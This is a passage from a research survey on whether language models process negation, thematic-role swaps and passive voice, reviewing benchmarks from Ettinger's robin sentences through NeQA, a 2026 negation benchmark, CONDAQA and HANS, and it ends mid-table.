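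Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, avoided the problem of unknown facts by using very easy ones. She took 18 nouns and their categories from a 1983 experiment on human readers and built 72 sentences from them. The test compares the probabilities of "bird" and "tree" as endings for "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in all 18 affirmative comparisons and in none of the 18 negated ones. Random guessing would have got about nine of the negated ones right, so a score of zero means that BERT chose every time as if "not" were absent.

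Results differed on a second set of 64 sentences. Half were things a person might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and half were stilted, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". BERT-large gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the natural negated sentences and none of the stilted ones, though each score rests on only eight comparisons. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements occur more often in the training text. BERT-large's other predictions support this explanation, since "easy" was its second choice for both "quitting is very ___" and "quitting isn't very ___".

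### Negation with a context

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, objected to the earlier tests because people rarely deny something unless somebody might believe it. Somebody watching an ostrich may say that birds cannot fly, and the same words may appear as a wrong option in an exam or as a joke in a dialogue. "Birds cannot breastfeed" is true, but hardly anyone writes it. A model trained to predict text could therefore rank "fly" first after "cannot" even if it processed the negation correctly. Human readers assume a default setting, something like a biology lesson, in which only true statements belong, but the test sentence alone does not supply that setting.

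Gubelmann and Handschuh wrote test items in which negation rules out a specific verb. One begins "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw" and continues "However, she does like to ___", where "draw" is wrong whatever the wider context. To make the test hard, they chose the excluded verb separately for each model and each person described. They had the model complete "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___" and excluded its top prediction, then repeated the test with its predictions at ranks 50, 100 and 200. Affirmative versions, in which Jessica tries to draw as often as possible, showed how often the model repeats the verb when repetition is acceptable. Combining 43 templates with lists of names and professions gave about 12 million possible sentences.

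The best model was a RoBERTa-large further trained on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia. It repeated the verb in about 52% of affirmative cases and about 8% of negated ones. Copying cannot explain the gap, because the negated items share more wording with the final sentence than the affirmative items do, so a model that copied familiar sequences would have made more errors on the negated items. When the second sentence said that Cleopatra, unlike the first person, does like to ___, the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time, so they were not simply avoiding any verb that had followed "doesn't".

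The weaker models were less reliable. A further-trained BERT-large repeated the excluded verb in almost 40% of cases when that verb was its top prediction, but in only about 2% when the verb was its 50th-ranked prediction. Negation therefore often failed to rule out a word that the model had ranked as likely. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, showed no clear sensitivity to negation.

These results refute the claim that models of this generation ignore "not". They are weaker evidence that missing context caused the earlier failures. In the Jessica items, the excluded word appears a few words before the blank, while in "A robin is not a ___" the model has to recall from training what a robin is and then avoid that answer. A model could complete the Jessica items correctly and still fail on the robin sentence for reasons unrelated to context.

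### GPT-style models and the effect of size

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested how models that write text from left to right handle negation. It covered open models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), GPT-3 with 175 billion, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its fill-in test has 3,360 negated statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of ___", each with a list of wrong endings such as "medicine" and "drug".

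The error score looks at the model's k most likely words and computes how much of their combined probability falls on the list:

error = (probability of the listed words among the top k) / (probability of all top k words)

If the top three words are "drug" at 0.30, "toy" at 0.10 and "food" at 0.10, the error is the share of their combined probability that falls on "drug", which is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. The error was 0.083 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, 0.172 for GPT-3 and 0.195 for InstructGPT. Error also grew with size among the smaller GPT-Neo models. When the researchers put the affirmative statement before the negated one, errors rose sharply because the models tended to repeat the word they had just seen.

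Truong and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to negation, but their score does not fully support this conclusion. It penalises only words listed as wrong answers, so a model that has learned nothing about ibuprofen and produces an unrelated noun gets a perfect score. In a similar test on opposites, GPT-J's predictions for "Greed is an antonym of ___" included "gods", which was not penalised. Larger models may therefore make more errors partly because they have learned more facts.

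InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on instructions, did worse than GPT-3 at filling in blanks but better on most tasks with fixed answer options. When asked whether two words were synonyms or antonyms, GPT-3 scored 50.1%, no better than chance, while InstructGPT scored 68.7%, or 78.0% when the prompt defined both terms. On negated pairs from SNLI, a standard natural language inference dataset, GPT-3 scored 26.7% and InstructGPT 64.0%.

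The exception was a set in which negation reverses an entailment. Owning a dog entails owning a mammal, but not owning a dog does not entail not owning a mammal. InstructGPT scored 47.0% on this set, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 40.0% when the prompt said that the question required reasoning about negation. Truong and colleagues think the model had learned that dogs are mammals but did not reverse the entailment when the sentence was negated. They warn that their main findings may not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT did well on hard items from these tests in a small trial in early 2023.

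#### Why more knowledge can mean more errors

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in multiple-choice questions. For *Beyond Positive Scaling*, they built NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions with two options each. One question asks what pushing on a pedal isn't an example of, and the options are "speed" and "force". The correct answer is "speed", because "force" was the answer to the original, affirmative question. For their experiments, the researchers used 100 questions, drawn from those whose affirmative versions larger models answered clearly better than smaller ones.

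In three of four model families, accuracy on the negated questions with a plain prompt fell as models grew, a pattern called inverse scaling. Zhang and colleagues explain it by splitting the task into answering the original question and telling a negated question from an affirmative one. Models got steadily better at answering the original question as they grew, but their ability to recognize negation stayed low until a certain size and then rose steeply.

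A short calculation shows how the two combine. Let a be the model's accuracy on the original questions and n the share of negated questions on which it takes account of the "not" and switches to the other option. If switching is independent of whether the model knows the answer, its accuracy on the negated questions is

n × a + (1 − n) × (1 − a)

A model that never switches its answer when a question is negated (n = 0) scores 1 − a on the negated questions. Raising its accuracy on the originals from 60% to 90% therefore lowers its accuracy on the negated questions from 40% to 10%, although its handling of negation has not changed. Higher accuracy on the originals lowers accuracy on the negated questions when n is below one half and raises it when n is above one half. If n rises past one half as models get larger, their accuracy on the negated questions follows a U-shaped curve, first falling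 and then recovering.

The decline reversed with stronger models and better prompts. GPT-3 showed inverse scaling with a plain prompt, meaning that larger models did worse. OpenAI's later GPT-3 series, which had additional training to suit human preferences, showed a U shape, in which performance fell and then rose with size. When the prompt included worked examples with written reasoning, larger models did better in all four families. The decline was real but limited to certain model sizes and prompts, so extrapolating it to larger models would have wrongly predicted further decline.

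A shorter version of NeQA, with 300 questions, was one of eleven prize-winners among 99 entries in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the contest in *Inverse Scaling* and class NeQA as a "distractor task", meaning that the harder question contains an easier one, here the same question without "not". Because anybody could make larger models look worse by swapping the labels on an easy quiz, they had crowd workers answer a sample of at least 50 items from each winning task. On NeQA, the workers agreed with the labels 98.0% of the time.

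### A benchmark from October 2026

Most of the models in these studies are several generations old. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on far more questions and found that they still often give the answer that the negation excludes. For example, a model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may reply "Madrid".

Their benchmark has 105,048 pairs of an original and a negated prompt, drawn from six existing test sets. PopQA and RippleEdits contain questions about facts about the world. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds contain documents about invented people and places, with questions that require reasoning over them. GQA and PTR contain questions about images. A program parsed each question, found the relation being asked about and negated it in four ways, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The rest of the prompt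 stayed the same, apart from small grammatical adjustments the researchers made to both versions.

The program produced 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models under test, then checked whether each negated question was grammatical, was unambiguous and negated the whole original question. It rejected 17.1% of the pairs, mostly because the negation did not cover the whole question. "Never" caused 84% of those failures because it adds an idea of time that the original lacks, as in "What is never the capital of India?"

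Yoon and colleagues score the answers in sequence, and only cases that pass one step go on to the next:

1. Original accuracy is the share of original questions that the model answers correctly.
2. The answer change rate is the share of those correct cases in which the model gives a different answer to the negated question.
3. Category preservation is the share of the changed answers that are still the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asks about a capital.

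The first step removes the weakness in Kassner and Schütze's overlap figures by leaving out answers that were wrong to begin with. These are the average results on the half of the benchmark reserved for testing:

| Model | Original accuracy | Answer changed | Answer repeated | Category preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
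| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

The models thus repeated a correct answer in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases. When they changed it, they nearly always named another thing of the right kind. In the Gemma family, larger models repeated themselves less, the reverse of the trend in the early NeQA results. The rates also varied widely between sources. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 73.7% of cases on GQA's image questions but in 34.9% on SynthWorlds.

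Comparisons between models need care because each model is scored only on the questions it first got right. Llama and OLMo cannot process images, so their averages cover four sources instead of six. On those four, GPT-5.6 Luna's average change rate is 42.4%, below OLMo's 46.0%, although OLMo is a small open model.

The third step checks the kind of answer but not whether it is true. This matters little for capitals, since almost any other city makes the negated sentence true. But a person may have two occupations, and a model that completes "The occupation of this person is not ___" with the second one has changed its answer and still written a false sentence. The repetition rates may therefore understate the errors.

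#### Confidence and favourite answers

The six open models repeated their original answers more often when they had assigned those answers higher confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the words in the answer. The strength of this link varied between models. Yoon and colleagues consider the link revealing because a model that has learned an answer well should be better able to exclude it. The further-trained BERT-large in Gubelmann and Handschuh's test similarly repeated the verbs it had rated most probable.

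Models also tended to repeat certain answers under negation. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" whenever a question asks what is not a country's capital will be right about Spain and wrong about France. Yoon and colleagues compared cases in which a model's most frequent answer under negation was also the original answer with cases in which it was not. The change rate was lower for the first group in 42 of 44 combinations of model and source. Some of this difference may come from the definition, because often repeating an original answer under negation can itself make that answer the most frequent one.

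### Did the models take "not" for a slip?

Nearly everything is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so the question is useless as a request for information. A helpful listener might assume that the "not" was a mistake and say "Madrid". The context objection therefore applies to questions too. If the models also treated the "not" as a mistake, giving the same answer with and without it would reflect a guess about what the user meant rather than a failure to process the negation.

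The checks by Yoon and colleagues establish that the questions are well formed and that the negation applies to what it should. The researchers told the judging model to assess "grammaticality, not naturalness" and not to fail a question merely because it would be unusual in conversation. Three of them applied the same criteria to 240 negated questions. Nobody gave the questions to people and recorded the answers, so there is no human repetition rate to compare with the models' 37% to 71%.

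The grading itself looks sound. Three researchers also reviewed Gemma 3 12B's answers to a second sample of 240 items, and the judge model agreed with their majority on 98% of the cases that required a verdict on repetition. But this review covered only one model, and the judge graded its own answers as well as those of the other models.

The instructions to the tested models matter more, but Yoon and colleagues print the judge's prompts and not the ones used with the questions. A person who suspected a slip would probably say so, for instance by answering "Madrid, if you mean the capital", and an instruction to reply with only a name would prevent that. Written reasoning could matter too, since it reversed the trend on NeQA. Yoon and colleagues give no reasoning settings for the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, so readers cannot tell whether those results were obtained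 with or without it.

Some of the evidence fits both readings. A listener who suspects a slip will correct it more readily when the intended question has an obvious answer, so the link with confidence does not distinguish a charitable guess from a failure to exclude. GPT-5.6 Luna's low score compared with OLMo's would be odd if repetition measured a simple lack of ability, but the steady improvement with size in the Gemma family suggests that it does.

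Other results make it less likely that the slip reading is a full explanation. A quarter of the program-generated pairs use "by no means", which is hard to type by accident. The main results average over the four forms of negation, so they do not show whether repetition fell where a slip was least plausible. On 150 of the 400 factual questions in a follow-up, Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer for some forms of negation and changed it for others. The slip reading also fits RippleEdits poorly, because its items are statements to complete. A model that repeats its answer there asserts, for example, that a footballer's occupation is not footballer. GPT-5.6 Luna made this kind of false statement in 56.4% of the cases it had originally answered correctly.

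Crowd workers agreed with NeQA's labels 98% of the time. Anyone who took the "not" for a slip would have picked the other option, so this almost never happened. People can evidently read an odd negated question literally. But a choice between two options looks like an exam, where questions like "Which of these is not ...?" are common. Readers have less reason to expect negation in an open question.

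I think the benchmark shows that models are undersensitive to the literal meaning of the questions, but not yet why. Later experiments in the same study examined the internals of four of the open models and found that "not" still had an effect there, though a weaker one, when the answer stayed the same. This is evidence against the idea that the models skip the word altogether. A behavioural test could separate the remaining explanations by giving the question a purpose, as Gubelmann and Handschuh did for fill-in sentences. If a model still answers "Madrid" after a user writes "I need a wrong option for a quiz. What is not the capital of Spain?", the answer can no longer plausibly be explained by the model treating "not" as the user's mistake.

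## Experiments that add negation or swap roles in labelled tasks

In a labelled task, a researcher takes an item with a known answer, adds or removes a negation, works out the new answer and checks whether the model's prediction changes to match. This avoids the problem with open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which have countless correct answers.

### Pairs for inference and reading

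Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*, built minimal pairs for NLI in English, Bulgarian, German, French and Chinese. They removed the negation from existing items, repaired the grammar and relabelled each edited item by hand. In one item, "My grandfather was not a nice man" contradicts "My grandpa was the nicest guy you'll ever meet!" Without "not", the label becomes neutral, because a nice man need not be the nicest. In another, "The rabbis were not impressed by these signs" entails that the rabbis saw the signs, and it still does without "not". A model that ignores "not" fails the grandfather pair and passes the rabbi pair. A model that associates "not" with one particular label can fail either pair.

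The rabbi label depends on what an ordinary reader would infer, because in strict logic, rabbis who never saw the signs were also not impressed by them. Most labels followed a simpler pattern when the negation was removed. In English, 73% of contradictions became entailments, 78% of entailments became contradictions, and 90% of neutral items stayed neutral.

Hartmann and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, on English NLI data. They took the items it labelled correctly with a negation and checked its answers on the same items without the negation. In English, mBERT was right on 71.5% of items whose correct label changed from contradiction to entailment, and on 65.0% of those that changed from entailment to contradiction. When the label changed from neutral to contradiction, it was right on only 42.9% of items in English and 6.7% in German. The German figure equals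 one correct answer in fifteen, so it may rest on very few items.

They also tested English pairs in which other researchers had inserted "not" instead of removing it. mBERT was right on 84.7% of the entailments that became contradictions, 54.8% of the neutral items that became contradictions, and 33.9% of the contradictions that became entailments. I read the gap between the first and last figures as the study's clearest sign that mBERT relies on a surface pattern. A model can learn from NLI training data to treat "not" as evidence of contradiction, and it will then look more sensitive to negation when contradiction is the right answer.

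Ravichander, Gardner and Marasovic built the reading comprehension dataset *CONDAQA* (2022) from Wikipedia paragraphs containing a negation. Crowd workers wrote questions about what the negated statement implies, then edited each paragraph in three ways, by paraphrasing the statement, changing the scope of the negation, and removing the negation. The dataset has 14,182 question-answer pairs. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), the workers started from 1,289 passages, and the more than 200 negation cues include affixes, as in "unlucky", and phrases such as "a lack of" and "instead of". A model therefore cannot find every negation by looking for the word "not".

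The consistency score counts a group of paragraph versions as correct only when every version gets the right answer. The best model in 2022, UnifiedQA-v2 with 3 billion parameters, scored 42%, and people scored 81%. If errors were independent across four versions, these scores would correspond to getting about 80% and 95% of individual answers right. People disagreed with the answer key at least once in nearly a fifth of the groups, which limits what can be concluded from a model's failures.

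### The same edit in six tasks

Otmakhova and colleagues added negation to items from six tasks, so their results show how much the effect of negation depends on the task. The table gives U, the percentage of pairs in which a model is right on exactly one version. Each task has about 100 pairs. The averages for dialogue, coreference, sentiment and entity recognition also include BERT, GPT-2 and T5.

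| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions in dialogue | 31.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| Coreference | 21.4 | 24.5 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 30.6 | 24.4 |
| Instruction following | 24.0 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Film-review sentiment | 16.7 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| School mathematics | 15.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.8 |
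| Entity recognition | 8.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 7.4 |

Entity recognition comes last because adding "not" does not change the correct answer. "Ronald will not travel to Iceland" names the same person and place as "Ronald will travel to Iceland". DeepSeek R1's 15.2% is weak evidence about negation, because its U was 15.0% when the edit changed only punctuation.

In the two-label tasks, U is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a program that never changes its answer, which is 53% for sentiment, 49% for coreference and 41% for dialogue. GPT-5's U is about a third of that score on sentiment, just under half on coreference and about three fifths on dialogue. GPT-2's U on dialogue, 39.0%, is close to what it would have scored by ignoring the edits.

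The tasks differ in how directly the negation bears on the answer. In a film review, negating the verdict usually reverses it. In the dialogue task, the model must compare the negated statement with every previous turn to decide whether the last turn contradicts any of them. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that models look for matching words across turns instead of checking the logic. They may be right, but the annotators agreed less on these dialogues than on the sentiment or coreference items, so some of the measured errors may be errors in the labels.

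Coreference labels are open to dispute in another way. In "Tony helped Jeff as he needed help", the pronoun refers to Jeff. If the ending is changed to "as he did not need help", Tony becomes the more likely referent, because someone who doesn't need help is free to give it, but grammar doesn't require this reading. A model that still picks Jeff has given the less plausible answer, which is a less serious error than labelling a bad review as good.

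Instruction following can be scored clearly, since a program can count capitalised words. But the reversed instruction may be harder or easier to carry out than the original, and models' results on this task fluctuate anyway. GPT-4o had a U of 11.0% even when the edit only added a word with "and" or "or", so perhaps half of the 23% average is not specific to negation.

The researchers also warned GPT-5 that the text had been altered to contain a negation. Its U rose by 4 points on mathematics, fell by 5 on instruction following and stayed the same on sentiment. With 100 items per task, shifts of this size could easily be due to chance. If GPT-5 had failed mainly by overlooking the negation, the warning should have helped more.

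### Swapping who did what

Otmakhova and colleagues also swapped thematic roles, turning "Bob sued Bill" into "Bill sued Bob". On coreference, U was 30.6% for BERT, 27.8% for GPT-2, 22.2% for GPT-4o, 20.8% for DeepSeek R1 and 16.7% for GPT-5. The average over all eight models was 21.9%, slightly below the average for negation.

There is a large difference despite the similar averages. Swapping the roles changed the correct answer in 82% of the items, so a model that kept its old answers would have had a U of 82%. All of these models had a U far below that, so they must have reacted to the new order of the names.

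But a program can react to the order of names without knowing who did what, for example by always picking the first person named. When the swap moves the correct answer from one name to the other, the program's answer moves too, so it is right both times or wrong both times, and neither outcome adds to U. Only the 18% of items whose correct answer stayed the same would add to U, so the program's U would be about 18%, close to GPT-5's, even if it was right only half the time. Such a program could be detected from its accuracy on each version, but not from U.

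Role swaps had less effect on dialogue and film reviews. On dialogue, the average U was 13.7%, and the larger models ranged from 7.4% for Claude 3.5 to 20.6% for GPT-4o. The average was 5.7% on film reviews, where the verdict seldom depends on who did something to whom.

### Memorisation and school mathematics

The mathematics problems come from GSM8K, a public collection that OpenAI released in 2021, so newer models may have been trained on the problems and their answers. Otmakhova and colleagues take the failures on negated problems as a sign of memorisation. On this view, a model given the altered varsity team problem, where the answer has changed from 17 to 7, still writes 17 because the text closely resembles the problem it memorised.

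The scores can't establish that. U records only whether an answer was right, and a wrong answer to the altered problem may not be the original answer. Even a count of original answers wouldn't distinguish recall from misreading, because a model that overlooks the added "not" and works out the problem afresh also gets 17. The other edits don't help either, because changing the names, spelling or style leaves the correct answer the same. Both sound arithmetic and recall would be expected to produce GPT-5's U of 0% to 4% on those edits.

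Some evidence from another benchmark points away from memorisation. Yoon and colleagues included questions about PhantomWiki's invented people, whose details a model has to take from documents in the prompt. Under negation, GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its original answer in 60.9% of the cases it had first got right, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 73.2%. Models can evidently repeat an old answer without having learned it in training. The PhantomWiki questions are not arithmetic problems, though, and recall may still play a part in GSM8K. Researchers could test this by adding the same negations to newly written problems and checking whether the failures disappear.

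Larger models did not clearly do better. For Llama 3.1, U on the negated problems was 22% with 8 billion parameters, 17% with 70 billion and 18% with 405 billion. The last two differ by one problem, and the 95% intervals of all three overlap widely. Across all thirteen kinds of edit, the average fell from 10.8% to 4.2%, then rose to 5.5%.

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that scale improves robustness only to superficial changes. I doubt that this is the right distinction, because rewriting a problem in casual English is hardly superficial, yet U on those rewrites fell from 16% for the smallest model to 6% for both larger ones. Negation was the only edit that changed the correct answer to any of the mathematics problems. The results fit an equally simple explanation, that larger models get better at keeping an answer that should stay the same but improve little at revising one that should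 change.

The two reasoning models did best on these problems, where a lower score is better. GPT-5 scored 7% and DeepSeek R1 scored 9%, while the other models scored 15% to 18%. Writing out the steps may help because the model has to use each quantity in its working, which makes a missed "not" easier to catch. The reasoning models did not have this advantage in instruction following.

### True negations and near misses

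A model can get the right label in all of these tasks without being able to identify a sentence's negation. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tests that ability directly with 1,261 multiple-choice items. Each gives a sentence and four candidates: its true negation, a version with the "not" in the wrong place, a statement that conflicts with the original without negating it, and a paraphrase.

Take "He submitted the report and attended the meeting". The version "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" conflicts with it, but if he did neither, both sentences are false. A true negation has to be true whenever the original is false, so it must say that he did not submit the report *or* did not attend the meeting. So and colleagues define negation recursively along these lines:

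Neg(P and Q) = Neg(P) or Neg(Q)

Neg(P or Q) = Neg(P) and Neg(Q)

Neg(if P, Q) = P and Neg(Q)

The researchers wrote the true and misplaced negations by hand, because language models often negated only part of the sentence when asked for a true negation.

Llama 3.1 8B made the same mistake when it took the test. With a definition in the prompt and no examples, it chose the wrong sentence on 46.2% of the items when it had to name an option by letter, and on 53.6% when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the four sentences. Random guessing would be wrong on 75% of the items. In both formats, more than 70% of the model's wrong choices were sentences with a misplaced negation.

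When the researchers compared probabilities, the misplaced negation misled the model more often in sentences joined by words like "and" (58.5%) than in those with the "not" inside a relative clause (25.0%), as in "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor". Fine-tuning on 3,772 sentences paired with their negations cut the overall error rate from 53.6% to 22.9%. Misplaced negations made up 86.5% of the remaining errors.

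The answer key follows from definitions that are stricter than everyday usage. "She is unhappy" counts as a conflicting statement, not as the negation of "She is happy", since she may be neither. Many people would probably negate "If it rains, the match will be cancelled" as "If it rains, the match won't be cancelled", but the rule for "if" requires "It rains and the match is not cancelled". The human participants did well on average, though some found the distinctions much harder than others did.

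### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

English can negate an adjective with a prefix ("incorrect") or a separate word ("not correct"). *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) compared the two forms on 29 models in July 2026. A typical prompt states that Savir must be at the party, then asks "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" Another version asks "Is it not correct that ...?" The correct answer to both is no. The researchers switched off written reasoning in every model where this was possible.

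Accuracy over all models was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Some of the strongest models dropped the most:

| Model | Prefix | "Not" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 69.5% | 44.6% |

The answer key for the "not" questions is open to serious dispute. People often ask questions like "Is it not correct that he will probably be there?" to invite agreement, and a listener who thinks he probably will be there would say yes. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest that it confuses the models.

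Their own figures suggest that the models were answering systematically rather than getting confused. Four of the fifteen question templates contain an invalid inference, for which the keyed answer is yes, so a model that always answered yes would score about 27%. Gemma 4 12B, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all scored below that. To score that low, a model has to distinguish valid inferences from invalid ones and then give the opposite of the keyed answer. If the responses are scored as answers to "Isn't it correct that ...?", Sonnet 4.6's score rises from 17.5% to 82.5% and Opus 4.7's from 20.8% to 79.2%, about the same as their results with the prefix.

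The result for "Is it not probable that ...?" fits this account less well. This wording can also invite agreement, but accuracy across all models was 56.5%, similar to accuracy on questions with a negative adjective. The wording around "not" apparently affects how models interpret the question.

The effect is smaller but still present where the answer key is reliable. Changing "Is it true that ...?" to "Is it false that ...?" lowered accuracy across all models from 71.0% to 58.4%. People don't use "Is it false that ...?" to invite agreement, so this drop is better evidence of trouble with negation than the much larger gap between "incorrect" and "not correct".

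### Stating what "not" means

In *Not What You Meant* (September 2026), Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues removed the ambiguity by telling the model how to interpret "not". Their test uses sets of rules in which "not p" holds by default when p cannot be established, much as a court presumes innocence until someone proves guilt. This idea has several precise versions, which can give different answers.

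Suppose that, under a set of rules, pump A is faulty if pump B is not, and pump B is faulty if pump A is not. Two accounts are consistent with these rules, one in which only A is faulty and one in which only B is. Under the *credulous* reading, A counts as faulty because it is faulty in at least one consistent account. Under the *skeptical* reading it does not, because it would have to be faulty in both. Under the *well-founded* reading, whether A is faulty is undefined. *SLDNF*, the procedure behind the programming language Prolog, never finishes, because it tries to settle A by checking B and B by checking A.

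Bao and colleagues generated 120 such rule sets, put them into English and asked about each under all four readings. Logic solvers computed the answers, so the key is beyond dispute once the prompt has named a reading. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
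| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |

When the prompt named no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other on all 120 rule sets. They gave a definite answer only when at least one consistent account existed and all such accounts agreed. Otherwise, they said the answer could not be determined. This policy is sensible, but it matches none of the four readings exactly.

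On the open questions of Yoon and colleagues, however, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the excluded answer in 39.7% of cases. The two results are compatible because the rule sets explicitly define "not" and come with a short list of possible answers, while "What is not the capital of Spain?" leaves it unclear what the user wants. The contrast makes a general inability to process negation a less likely explanation for the repeated answers. It doesn't prove that Sonnet 5 treated the "not" as a mistake, since the tasks differ in many other ways, and Bao and colleagues tested the strongest models on artificial rule sets of a single size.

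The open models' scores overstate their ability on some items and understate it on others. Some rule sets have no consistent account, so the skeptical answer is yes because no account can contradict the conclusion. A model that misses the inconsistency and simply follows the chain of rules also answers yes. Two of the open models got 23 and 25 of 30 such items right under the skeptical reading, but only 3 and 2 of the same 30 under the credulous one. DeepSeek-R1 32B's score understates its ability on items whose correct answer was "undefined". Its written reasoning reached that conclusion 80% of the time, but it chose the matching option only 26% of the time.

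Reordering the rules, which does not affect the correct answer, changed the open models' answers in 54% to 67% of cases, compared with 15% for o4-mini, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The open models did much better when they only had to translate the rules into a formal program and a solver worked out the answer. On a separate set of 44 rule sets under the well-founded reading, Qwen2.5-coder 32B rose from 59% to 95% and Llama 3 8B from 49% to 74%. So they could mostly read the rules but often failed to apply them. Fine-tuning a small model on worked solutions raised its score from 18 to 40 of 44 when the test items used the same kind of story as the training items, but with the same logic in abstract wording, its score fell from 30 to 28.

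## Experiments with passive voice and other rewordings

Switching a sentence between active and passive voice changes the grammatical subject and the word order but keeps the thematic roles. In both "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge was paid by the actor", the actor hands over the money. A model can match these sentences by their shared words alone, without using grammar. A model that does this will also accept "The actor was paid by the judge" as a match, although there the judge pays the actor. To expose this shortcut, a test needs passives with the roles reversed as well as passives that keep them.

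### The word-overlap shortcut in HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built both kinds of passive into HANS, a set of NLI items in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They generated 1,000 items from each of 30 templates. Any noun in the core vocabulary could plausibly be the agent or the patient, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, as it could with "The book read the student".

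The HANS experiments covered four models trained on MNLI, a large NLI dataset written by crowd workers. The models were DA, which compares the words of the two sentences without regard to their order; ESIM, which reads the words in order; SPINN, which receives a parse of each sentence; and BERT. The premises below follow the HANS patterns, and the hypothesis is always "The actor paid the judge".

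| Premise | Correct answer | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | entailment | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | not entailment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The judge paid the actor. | not entailment | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

A program that always answered "entailment" would score almost the same, and the first row alone would make all four models seem to understand the passive. DA could not have done better overall, because it ignores word order and so has to give both passive premises the same answer. The other three models could use word order and still failed, although BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test items.

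McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. In MNLI's training set, the overlap shortcut gives the right label for 2,158 items and the wrong one for 261, so it works for 89% of the items it applies to. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the premise, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can handle those by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction and keep using the shortcut for everything else. BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, since it did well at matching verbs to their subjects in other tests. Later researchers have looked for role information directly in models' activations.

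BERT didn't always follow the shortcut, and correctly rejected 39% of items like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". Like the models, people found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of the whole set, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so their mistakes don't follow the models' pattern.

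Retraining could also replace one surface rule with another. When the added examples included reversed passives but no entailed ones, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the model had learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

### Passives in five tasks

HANS tested models from 2019 or earlier on one task. Otmakhova and colleagues tried passives on newer models and several tasks. The table gives U for their passives, and the last row gives the average U over all the kinds of change they tried on each task. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and T5 only on the classification tasks.

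| Model | Coreference | Instruction following | Entity recognition | Contradictions in dialogue | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35.8 | – | 7.8 | 9.0 | – |
| GPT-2 | 34.7 | – | 10.8 | 11.0 | – |
| T5 | 41.1 | – | 5.7 | 7.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
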